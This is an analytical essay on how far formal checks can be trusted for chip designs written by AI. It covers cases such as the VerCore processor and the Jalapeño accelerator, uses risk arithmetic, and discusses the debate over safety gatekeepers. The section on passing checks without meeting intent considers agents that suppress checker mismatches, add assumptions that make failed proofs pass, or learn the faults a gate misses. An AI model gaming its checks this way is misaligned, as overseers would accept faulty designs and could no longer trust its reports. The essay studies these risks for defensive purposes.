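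Google says AlphaEvolve's proposed rewrite had to pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still worked correctly, but doesn't name the methods. Equivalence checking would be the obvious choice. If Google used it, the rewrite should have added no functional bugs unless an assumption was false or the tool was faulty. Any bug already in the old circuit would remain.

In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, says that a circuit design proposed by AlphaEvolve went into the silicon of the next-generation TPUs. This may be the circuit from the earlier announcement or a later one. Neither announcement mentions bugs, but both are lists of successes, so this is only weak evidence that there were none.

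Google has also used AI on TPUs in a way that has little bearing on functional bugs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, Google's AlphaChip system mostly decides where to place blocks of circuitry on the chip and doesn't invent the design.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is a chip that OpenAI built with Broadcom to run language models. Tom's Hardware considers it probably the strongest example of AI-assisted chip design in real silicon. According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped explore implementations, shorten the design and verification loops, and optimise the arithmetic circuits. OpenAI hasn't claimed that AI invented the architecture, and Tom's Hardware concludes that people remained responsible for it.

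At the Hot Chips conference, OpenAI compared some AI-assisted circuits with human baselines and reported a 56% improvement for a 16-bit floating-point multiplier and a 10% smaller matrix unit. Engineers can use a baseline circuit as the reference for an equivalence check, as with the TPU circuit. In its account of the results, OpenAI doesn't say whether its engineers ran such a check, or what checks the design had to pass before tape-out.

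*OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the chip taped out in November 2025 and that all the published results come from A0, its first stepping. Three large open models running on this silicon scored about as well on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as they do on Nvidia's chips. These scores are good evidence against gross errors in the arithmetic, but much weaker evidence against rare ones like the Pentium's division bug, because a language model can usually give the same answer if one of its many multiplications is slightly off.

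A second stepping, B0, was already at the factory in August 2026. Shan and colleagues describe it as an optimisation that provides about 25% more performance per watt, and mention no functional bug. A new stepping can also include unannounced fixes, so B0 doesn't settle whether the first stepping had functional bugs. OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production, so nobody could yet have counted the bugs that escaped into production.

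The project's speed may have added risks. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the specification converged during the design work and that major changes landed up to the day of the RTL freeze. Such changes can make finished proofs obsolete, although AI may help engineers update and rerun the checks faster. OpenAI says it went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, but that figure doesn't show how many bugs the checks missed.

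### New processors from a written specification

Earlier language models produced much smaller designs. Kundu's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* mentions DAVE, a 2020 model that generated simple logic circuits, and an 8-bit processor that GPT-4 reportedly designed in 2023.

*Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes an AI agent that turned a 219-word requirements document into the layout of a small RISC-V processor, VerCore, in 12 hours. The agent wrote the RTL and test benches and did the physical design. Its users gave it access to Spike, an existing RISC-V instruction set simulator, and told it to check that VerCore behaved the same way. Because Spike comes from a separate project, this comparison can catch some cases where the agent misunderstands a RISC-V instruction.

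The comparison with Spike exposed a bug in how VerCore handles jumps. When a program jumps, the processor has to discard the instruction it has already fetched from the next address. In one test, a jump at hexadecimal address 2008 led to 2020, but VerCore also executed the instruction at 200C, which wrote to register x5. Spike's record showed a write to x2 at that point. The agent traced the mismatch to the faulty logic.

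Krishna and colleagues describe only simulation, with no property checking or equivalence checking. The tests included CoreMark, a standard benchmark, and a program that calculates MD5 checksums. Ordinary programs like these can easily miss a bug that appears only with an unusual combination of instructions. The agent also reviewed its own plans, and it approved its design for integrating the multiplier after reporting no critical issues and two major concerns. Self-review is less reassuring than review by someone else, because the agent may overlook the same problems in review that it overlooked in planning.

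VerCore existed only in simulation when Kundu wrote about it. The agent had laid it out with an academic design kit that models a 7-nanometre manufacturing process.

In August 2026, Architect Labs announced that its AI system had "generated and fully verified" an AI accelerator called Redwood. Two people wrote the specification. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026), reports the developers' claims that all blocks reached 95% code and functional coverage, and that the first RTL they moved from simulation to an FPGA showed no errors. OpenTitan's gate requires 100% coverage apart from waived exceptions, so "fully verified" overstates 95%. A clean first run on an FPGA would be impressive, but how much it shows depends on what the developers ran and for how long. Architect Labs is preparing to manufacture Redwood but has not yet taped it out.

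People kept more control in *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026). Agents extended a simple RISC-V processor and verified it, while a person set the goals, approved the work and decided when to stop. Records of the agents that made the changes include 115 RTL simulations, 40 FPGA implementations and only 4 runs on a physical FPGA board, which tested the design outside the simulator.

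### No escape rate for AI-generated silicon

| Design | What the AI produced | Checks that the makers describe | Manufactured by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU arithmetic circuit | Rewrite of existing RTL | "Robust verification methods" | Yes, if it is the circuit Dean describes |
| Jalapeño | Optimised arithmetic circuits and help with implementation | AI-assisted verification, no details | Samples |
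| VerCore | Complete RTL and layout | Simulation against Spike | No |
| Redwood | Complete RTL and firmware | Simulation with 95% coverage, FPGA | No |

None of these accounts gives an escape rate for AI-generated silicon, though one may exist elsewhere. These cases could not provide one because only two of the designs have reached silicon, and neither Google nor OpenAI has described its checks in detail or published a list of the bugs it found afterwards. In both cases, people designed the chip's architecture and AI worked on parts of the chip. VerCore and Redwood, the two complete designs by AI, have not been manufactured, so none of their bugs can have reached silicon.

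The accounts also don't report any bug that a formal check of AI-written RTL missed. But none of the makers says it used property checking or equivalence checking, so the lack of such reports isn't evidence that formal checks catch bugs in these designs.

### AI on the checking side

AI is already common in verification, at least by a wide definition. Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 industry survey use AI beyond evaluations and pilot projects, but only 9.0% say it is broadly integrated across the verification flow. The most common uses are debugging, generating tests and test benches, and analysing coverage.

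The survey counts established machine-learning methods and optimisation techniques as AI, along with generative AI, so it doesn't distinguish a team that uses an older statistical method to choose which tests to rerun from one that uses a language model to write properties. The figures don't show how many projects accept AI-written RTL and can't show whether AI contributed to the survey's low rate of first-silicon success.

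AI can also find bugs that other checks have missed. Sun and colleagues used language models to write test programs for a mature RISC-V processor, based on past bug patterns and the processor's internal organisation. They ran the programs on FPGA copies of the processor and compared the results with those from an instruction simulator. They found several previously unknown bugs, even though the processor had already gone through several successful tape-outs.

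In that arrangement, the simulator determines the correct result, so a poorly chosen test wastes time but can't make a wrong result look right. Mistakes are more serious when a language model writes the properties, because the properties define what counts as correct.

### The same error in the design and its properties

A model can write properties before or after it has seen the RTL, and *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) explains the trade-off. Properties based only on the specification are more independent of the designer's mistakes, but the model may have trouble matching them to the right signals and clock cycles. Properties based on the RTL are more likely to run but may reproduce its errors.

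*LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) demonstrates this risk with a full adder, a circuit that adds two bits, A and B, and a carry C from the previous position. The carry it passes on should be 1 if at least two of the three bits are 1:

(A ∧ B) ∨ (B ∧ C) ∨ (A ∧ C)

The designer in the example has written this instead:

(A ∧ B) ∨ ((B ∧ C) ∧ (A ∧ C))

The second half is now 1 only if all three bits are 1, and in that case A ∧ B is already 1, so the formula reduces to A ∧ B. It gives the wrong carry in two of the eight possible cases, 1 + 0 + 1 and 0 + 1 + 1. A model that reads this RTL may write the property that the carry is 1 exactly when A and B are both 1. The faulty adder satisfies this property for every input, so a property checker will prove it.

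In the experiment, a language model generated 14 assertions from the faulty RTL. The formal tool JasperGold could prove only five of them on a correct adder. Some of the other nine may have been wrong for reasons other than copying the designer's error, but an engineer who relied on them might accept the faulty adder and reject a correct one.

Properties written from the specification can't catch an error in the specification itself. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent first writes a structured specification and then uses it to create, test and correct the RTL. If the agent misunderstands the task, the RTL and the tests can contain the same mistake, so the RTL passes. The main protection is then the person working with the agent, who needs to check the specification as well as the test results.

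Ambiguous specifications are harder to handle because there may be no error to find. *A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a circuit that receives eight bits one at a time and outputs them together, with a "valid" signal to indicate when the output is ready. The specification allows this signal either in the cycle in which the eighth bit arrives or one cycle later, but the benchmark's tests accept only the later cycle. The generated circuit followed the specification but failed the tests. The researchers' audit could not detect the problem because it checks only whether a circuit follows the specification, and both readings pass.

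That ambiguity surfaced because the circuit and the tests had different authors, who chose different readings. If one model had written both, both would probably have followed the same reading, and the circuit would have passed the tests. A neighbouring block designed for the other reading could then take its data in the wrong cycle.

When a generated design fails a test, the test can be at fault. In the same study, two designs passed tests that the system had generated from the specification but failed the benchmark's official tests. In one case, the official test bench referred to outputs that its reference module didn't have, so the simulation stopped before it tested anything. That defect is a good reason to blame the benchmark, whereas the design's success on the system's own tests would not have been enough.

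Specifications written by people can also contradict designs that people have already verified. *Verify the Verifier* (2026) used language models to compare documentation with RTL and found several contradictions in OpenTitan. For example, according to the documentation for its random number generator, the hardware acknowledges a request after all the requested random data has been consumed. The RTL sends the acknowledgment as soon as it has generated the data, before software reads it. If an AI built this block from the documentation, the block could behave differently from OpenTitan's, and a property based on the same sentence would pass.

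In the same study, a language model wrote assertions to catch bugs planted in OpenTitan blocks. Of the 167 assertions that reached the formal tool, 71 qualified and 86 were false positives. The tool could reject the false positives automatically because they also failed on the original design. Some had looked correct in simulation because they flagged the planted bug and raised no alarm on the original. A completely new design has no trusted original to check against, so engineers would have to investigate the false alarms themselves.

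### Passing the checks without meeting the intent

An AI that searches for high-scoring designs can exploit whatever the scoring leaves out. InfoQ (2026) makes this point about AlphaEvolve and gives the example of fast code with subtle errors the tests don't catch. It is a general warning about software, and InfoQ doesn't cite a hardware case.

The VerCore project is a mild example in hardware. Its requirements document capped the average at 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. Krishna and colleagues found that without this line, the agent sometimes produced a processor that was significantly slower on branches. Such a processor could meet every written requirement and still not be what the users wanted. This looks like an ordinary specification gap, and nothing suggests the agent was trying to evade the test.

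The agent also adapted VerCore to its checker. According to its design notes, the processor suppresses writes to register x0 so that they don't appear in the comparison with Spike. This is harmless, because x0 always contains zero in a RISC-V processor. But an agent could hide a real bug by suppressing a mismatch in the same way.

Neither example involves a wrong circuit that passed a formal check, and it is unclear whether an agent has produced one elsewhere. An agent has the most opportunity to do so when it can change the properties as well as the design. In *Bridging the Semantic Gap from Natural Language Specifications to RTL* (2026), failed proofs lead to joint revisions of the RTL, the specification and the properties. This is useful when the specification is ambiguous. But with the arbiter that grants both requests at once, an agent could make the failed property pass either by repairing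 the logic or by adding an assumption that the requests never coincide. Requiring a person to approve every change to the properties and assumptions after the first failed proof could guard against such an assumption.

Automatic tests can catch some weak properties. Krishnamurthy, Chitnis and Prodromakis (2026), in *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification*, plant faults in the RTL and reject assertions that don't respond to them, along with those that pass vacuously. But this method can't identify a property that is precise and wrong. The property that the adder's carry equals A ∧ B would pass the test because any planted fault that changes the carry violates it, even one that corrects the designer's mistake.

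## Estimating the risk that remains after the gate

There is no known escape rate for AI-generated silicon, so anyone who accepts an AI-written design because it passed its checks has to estimate the remaining risk another way. In Siemens's 2026 industry survey, only 5% of IC/ASIC participants said their project had reached production without a respin, but this does not mean that a design that passes its checks has a 95% chance of being faulty.

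The main problem with this conclusion is that the survey counts whole projects, and one serious flaw anywhere on a chip can force a respin. If a chip has 200 blocks, each with an independent 1.5% chance of a serious flaw, the probability that all 200 are sound is 0.985^200, or about 5%. Such chips would match the survey result even though about 98.5% of their blocks were sound.

Even 1.5% would be a poor estimate of what a formal gate misses, because the respin rate also reflects analog flaws, planned respins, blocks that probably never went through property checking, and bugs that engineers caught in the samples.

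The survey figure isn't an upper limit on the risk either, because a chip counted as a first-silicon success can still have undiscovered bugs, and a language model may make different mistakes from the engineers in the survey.

### Expected escapes for each class of bug

A better estimate treats each class of bug separately. If a design starts with N bugs of one class and the gate misses a share m of them, N × m bugs of that class escape on average. The expected total is the sum over all classes:

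E = N₁m₁ + N₂m₂ + …

The formula applies to a design that someone repairs until it passes, and it holds even if the bugs are related. The table uses invented numbers for two classes of bug. An implementation bug departs from a correct specification, and a proof nearly always catches it. A specification bug arises when the design and the properties are based on the same wrong or incomplete description, so only a reviewer or a full-chip test is likely to find it.

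| Invented case | Implementation bugs that escape | Specification bugs that escape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 × 0.1% = 0.1 | 10 × 30% = 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Three times as many implementation bugs | 300 × 0.1% = 0.3 | 10 × 30% = 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Three times as many specification bugs | 100 × 0.1% = 0.1 | 30 × 30% = 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Gate misses twice the share of specification bugs | 100 × 0.1% = 0.1 | 10 × 60% = 6.0 | 6.1 |

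The total number of bugs is therefore a poor measure of the risk. A generator that makes 10 implementation bugs and 20 specification bugs makes 30 in total, compared with 110 in the original case, but about 6.0 of them are expected to escape, compared with 3.1. In the original case, even a perfect proof tool would reduce the expected escapes only from 3.1 to 3.0.

This is why human escape rates don't carry over directly to AI-generated hardware. These rates depend on how many bugs people make and what share of them the gate misses, and both can be different for a language model. A good formal gate catches most of the extra bugs if the model makes many more slips than an engineer but understands the task equally well. It misses most of the extra bugs that come from misreading the task more often. The last row of the table shows what could happen if one model writes both the design and the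 properties and makes the same mistakes in both.

The real values of N and m are unknown, but the invented mix may be too favourable. It starts with specification bugs at 9% of the total, whereas about 28% of the Pentium 4's bugs came from sources such as miscommunication and poor documentation. Proofs can also miss entire further classes of bug, such as a kind of data leak that no property forbids.

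If one in ten of the 3.1 escaped bugs is serious, the expected number of serious bugs is 0.31. If these bugs occur independently and at random, the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.31), or 27%. This residual risk in this example would fall to about 1% if only the implementation bugs remained.

Research on software gives some idea of the specification bugs language models make. One programming task in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) asks for the rectangle with the smallest P²/S, where P is the perimeter and S the area. A language model wrote a specification that required valid side lengths but not the smallest P²/S, so a program that returned any valid rectangle could pass a formal proof. In another task, a model wrote a specification that rejected correct answers. A team is much more likely to notice this error, because correct programs keep failing.

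*SWE-Proof* (2026), which asks language models to fix real software problems and prove the fixes correct, states that nothing can guarantee that a specification matches informal intent. It instead tries to refute each specification, using evidence such as human-written tests. This can reduce m for specification bugs, but only as far as the tests capture what the user wanted.

### How many candidates were faulty to begin with

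Language models also make it cheap to generate many designs and discard those that fail. The risk then depends on the quality of the candidates as well as on the gate. Suppose that a share q of the candidates is faulty, and that the gate passes a share b of the faulty ones and all of the sound ones. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an accepted design is faulty is

qb / (qb + 1 − q).

The table shows the effect in whole numbers. It again uses invented values, with 10,000 candidates and a gate that passes 2% of the faulty ones.

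| Faulty candidates | Faulty designs that pass | Sound designs that pass | Share of accepted designs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (50%) | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 180 | 1,000 | 15% |
| 9,900 (99%) | 198 | 100 | 66% |

The gate is equally strict in all three rows. It looks reliable in the first row because half the candidates are sound, but in the last row so few are sound that the faulty designs that pass outnumber them. The risk in the last row would fall below 1% only if the gate passed no more than about one in 10,000 faulty designs.

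A real gate also rejects some sound designs, for instance because a proof doesn't finish in time, and this raises the share of accepted designs that are faulty. In the first row, that share rises from 2% to almost 4% if only half the sound designs pass.

An engineering team seldom knows q, but it can estimate it roughly from how often candidates fail. In the first row, 49% of candidates fail, and in the last row, 97% do. When a candidate passes after a long run of failures, the team therefore has reason to examine it more closely, unless most of the failures were false alarms or unfinished proofs.

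### More attempts at the same gate

Drawing more independent candidates makes it more likely that one passes, but no more likely that the one that passes is sound. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula for a system that generates N candidates for a task and submits a random one of those the verifier accepts. If a is the probability that a candidate is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, the probability of submitting a correct answer is

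(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

If 99% of candidates are faulty and the gate passes 2% of the faulty ones, a is 1% and s is 2.98%. A single attempt yields an accepted design about 3% of the time, and 100 attempts yield at least one 95% of the time. The share of accepted designs that are correct, a/s, is about 34% regardless of the number of attempts, so about 66% are faulty.

This holds for one task at a time. Over a mixture of easy and hard tasks, retries raise the share of accepted designs that are faulty, because they add more designs for the hard tasks. Suppose 50% of candidates are faulty on half the tasks and 99% on the other half, and the gate still passes 2% of faulty candidates. If the model gets one attempt at each task, most accepted designs are for easy tasks, and 5.5% of all accepted designs are faulty. If it keeps trying until something passes, half of the accepted designs are for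 hard tasks, and the faulty share rises to 34%.

Difficulty varies this much in other fields. Iyengar reports that one small language model solved 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average, but almost never solved 44 of them. There is no comparable figure for hardware blocks, but an adder and a cache controller are unlikely to be equally hard. A team can limit the problem by passing a task to an engineer after a set number of failed attempts.

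*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) also concludes that more computing power can't separate false passes from true ones when the verifier is imperfect, as unit tests are. It makes an exception for proof checkers, because they guarantee that a statement they verify is correct. For hardware, that guarantee covers only the statement proved. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck* that a proof of a narrower property than the one requested passes every check.

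### Generators that learn from the verdicts

A generator that learns from the gate's results is harder to assess. Suppose developers train the model that generated the 10,000 candidates, 9,900 of them faulty, by rewarding every design that passes. The model gets the same reward for each of the 100 sound designs and each of the 198 faulty ones that pass. If it learns to produce more of both kinds in the same proportion, eventually everything it generates will pass.

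The share of faulty designs among those accepted is still 66%. But b has risen from 2% to 100%, because the model now makes only the faults that the gate misses. An engineer who still used the 2% measured before training would calculate a risk of about 4%, even if they knew exactly how many candidates were faulty.

Training may also change the proportion of faulty designs. A design that satisfies only a few weak properties is often simpler than one that does the whole job, so it may be easier for the model to learn to produce. If training tripled the ratio of these faulty designs to sound ones, 86% of the accepted designs would be faulty.

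Feedback can also help, because a counterexample often reveals a real bug, and a generator that repairs it lowers q. The risk is greatest when the generator can learn what the gate doesn't check, so a team could withhold some properties and tests from it and use them only for a final check. This protection weakens if the team repeatedly sends failures from the final check back to the generator and retries.

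Iyengar also found that b depends on the generator. On three sets of programming tasks, wrong answers from stronger models passed the tests more often than wrong answers from weaker models. Comparing stronger and weaker models is not the same as training a model on a gate's verdicts, and the finding comes from software tests, not hardware proofs. It is still a good reason not to treat b as a fixed property of the gate. An experiment with planted bugs measures b only for those bugs, and the faults of next year's generator may be harder to detect.

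Adding another check helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Running the same property checker again with the same properties adds nothing. Using several language models as reviewers may help less than expected, because they can miss the same faults. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems were accepted as correct by at least six of eight language-model judges.

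### What a clean record proves

A company might hope to avoid these calculations by pointing to its experience. Suppose each of n independent trials reveals a failure with probability p. The probability that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% confidence level makes this probability equal to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is approximately the natural logarithm of 20. After 100 clean trials, the failure probability could still be 3%, and it takes about 300 clean trials to lower the upper bound to 1%. The approximation is too rough for very small n. If both of the AI-assisted circuits known to have reached silicon were flawless, the exact upper bound on the probability of a fault would be 78%.

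The same arithmetic applies to testing the gate. To show with 95% confidence that it passes no more than 2% of faulty designs, engineers have to run about 150 faulty designs through it, and it must reject all of them. To show that it passes no more than one in 10,000, the limit required in the earlier example, they need about 30,000. The faulty designs also have to resemble the generator's real mistakes, so engineers can't rely only on simple changes such as swapping a plus for a minus.

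Independence is also hard to achieve. A hundred blocks that one model wrote from similar specifications may all share the same misunderstanding of a bus protocol. If no neighbouring block has exposed it yet, the hundred clean results provide closer to one trial's worth of evidence than a hundred.

For a single chip in operation, each hour of use is a trial. Suppose dangerous failures must occur less than once per billion hours. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence takes three billion hours without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one chip or 34 years for 10,000 chips running in parallel. Testing many copies in parallel is valid for functional bugs because every copy has the same bugs, but the copies must run varied software that represents real use.

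Littlewood and Strigini examined this problem for critical computer systems in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, which, according to their 2011 retrospective, they submitted in 1990. They considered testing, statistical models of how reliability improves as engineers remove bugs, models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. Each can support only a limited claim, and combining them supports a stronger one, but not one strong enough for the most critical uses. They concluded that nobody had a way to validate the dependability those uses require in systems that rely on complex software.

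Chips with complicated logic pose the same difficulty because their functional bugs, like software bugs, are design errors that stay hidden until certain inputs trigger them. A proof can cover far more inputs than any test, but engineers can be no more confident in the result than they are in the proof's specification and assumptions. If they think there is a 1% chance that an important property is wrong, a flawless proof of that property doesn't justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

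In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) suggest that a self-driving car that has driven a million miles without a test driver intervening probably fails less than once in a million miles. The evidence supports "probably" but nothing stronger, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of a clean million miles, and the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is three per million miles. They add that the inference breaks down if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. The same problem arises for chips, whose conditions change whenever customers run new software on them.

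### The dispute over gatekeepers

Some AI safety researchers want to put a formal check, often called a gatekeeper, between a powerful AI and the outside world, so that the AI's outputs take effect only after passing it. In Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, a world model predicts the effects of an output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the output meets the specification in that model. A hardware gate works in much the same way but has a much smaller world to model.

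Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that a specification may not match what people intended. They cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A simple stand-in for the real goal may work in normal situations but fail when a capable AI optimises for it, so the specification may need to be highly accurate. They expect AI to help by proposing and criticising specifications and by finding cases where two candidates differ.

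They are concerned that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They propose building systems from simple modules, including microprocessors, that come with physics-based proofs and a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. This would address the gap between the silicon and its model, but it goes well beyond current property checking, which treats signals as ones and zeros.

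They also suggest that AI could re-implement existing software and hardware in a form that formal verification has shown to be free of bugs. The specification would be the intended function of the old system, which the AI would have to infer from its code. Proving the new design equivalent to the old one is easier, but it would preserve the old bugs. To infer the intended function, the AI has to decide which behaviours are bugs and which are features that somebody relies on.

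In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to physical machines. His example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee against certain errors in the code, but not against a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer. He also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with the same transistors and wires and no hidden backdoor.

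This objection is weaker than it sounds for functional bugs. Chipmakers compare the netlist with the RTL and test every chip for manufacturing defects, so they have good evidence that an ordinary chip matches its design. That evidence is much weaker if someone may have tampered with the chip. Dickson's other objection is more relevant here. He accepts that AI is likely to help find proofs but sees little evidence that it will soon help as much with modelling and specification, where he thinks many of the greatest difficulties lie.

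Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing library, makes a similar argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He sees a substantial difficulty in each gap between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. In his view, a world model and a safety specification shift the problem rather than solve it, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world.

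Nora Ammann, a co-author of the original proposal, replied to both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that most approaches to AI safety have trouble capturing what people intend, and that a formal specification at least makes the attempt explicit, so other people can examine it. Narrow AI systems could help by producing surprising consequences and counterexamples. She suggests using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people would also need to trust that nobody has tampered with the hardware. She lists verified hardware among the most useful applications.

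In the discussion under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a critic called it "risible" to claim that people will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. The critic favoured monitoring systems while they run, but thought this would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

The history of chip verification partly supports both sides. Intel has specified and proved non-trivial properties of arithmetic circuits for decades, though these properties are much narrower than the safety of a general AI system. Its engineers also had good reason to monitor the assumptions behind their proofs, because many of those assumptions needed correction. When a guarantee depends on assumptions, having the guarantee makes it more useful to monitor them.

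The disagreement is also smaller for hardware blocks than for AI in general. Hatfield-Dodds says he broadly favours using AI to develop formally verified tools and software, as long as nobody treats this as a substitute for other safety work. Dickson also thinks verifying code is worthwhile. Both mainly object to broad claims about effects in the physical world, such as a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. Harmlessness is far harder to specify than the correct output of a multiplier.

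The British research agency ARIA, which funds work on gatekeepers, has moved in this direction. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable gatekeepers. In an interview published in November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's leadership described a broader set of tools for mathematical assurance, including software and hardware verification. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight projects, with £22 million in funding, to test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Success would show that such proofs can become cheaper, but it would answer Dickson only if the projects also measure how often the specifications are wrong.

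### Where the risk can be small

An AI rewrite of a working circuit avoids most of these problems if the old circuit serves as the reference for an equivalence check, because the rewrite then adds hardly any specification bugs. In the invented example, this would reduce the expected escapes from 3.1 to 0.1, plus any bugs already in the reference. Even if the AI made ten times as many implementation bugs as a person, only one would escape on average.

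Trusted references also exist for some new designs. Integer addition has a short mathematical definition, and a RISC-V processor has a public manual and independent simulators. A reference doesn't help check behaviour it leaves out, such as power-saving modes or the timing of signals to neighbouring blocks.

A narrow block also gives a generator fewer chances to misinterpret the task. Suppose a small block starts with one implementation bug and a 1% chance of a specification bug, and the gate misses the same shares as before. The expected number of escapes is 0.001 + 0.003 = 0.004, or one per 250 blocks. That may be acceptable for one block, but a chip with 1,000 of them would have four escapes on average, plus any errors in how the blocks work together, so someone still has to check the whole chip.

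AI may be able to help clarify an ambiguous specification before anyone writes a proof. *Intent Formalization* (2026) uses the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, the user may want 1, 2, 3, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, which drops every number that occurs more than once. A tool can show the user both results and ask which is right, so the user doesn't have to read a formula. In hardware, it could show an engineer two timing diagrams and ask which one the neighbouring block requires. The engineer has to know the answer, but the choice no longer depends on a guess by the model.

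Easier proofs could also reduce risk in designs that people write. Most projects in the 2022 survey did no property checking, and unfinished proofs let bugs through even at Intel. If AI makes it practical to prove blocks that teams would otherwise only simulate, fewer implementation bugs will get past the gate.

Post-silicon validation is a second barrier, as it was for the three bugs that reached silicon in the Core i7's formally verified cluster. If validation caught 80% of the 3.1 escapes in the invented example, about 0.6 would reach customers. In the case where 99% of candidates were faulty, a further test that caught 90% of the faulty designs that had passed the gate, and rejected no sound ones, would reduce the faulty share of accepted designs from 66% to 17%.

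How well that second barrier works depends on the time and effort engineers put into it. Shipped processors have dozens of errata even after months of testing at full speed, and a small company with one AI-generated chip may not have the time or staff for that much testing. It can try the design on an FPGA first. The FPGA runs the same RTL, so it can reveal protocol errors, but its circuit is different, so it will usually miss problems with the final chip's clocks or power.
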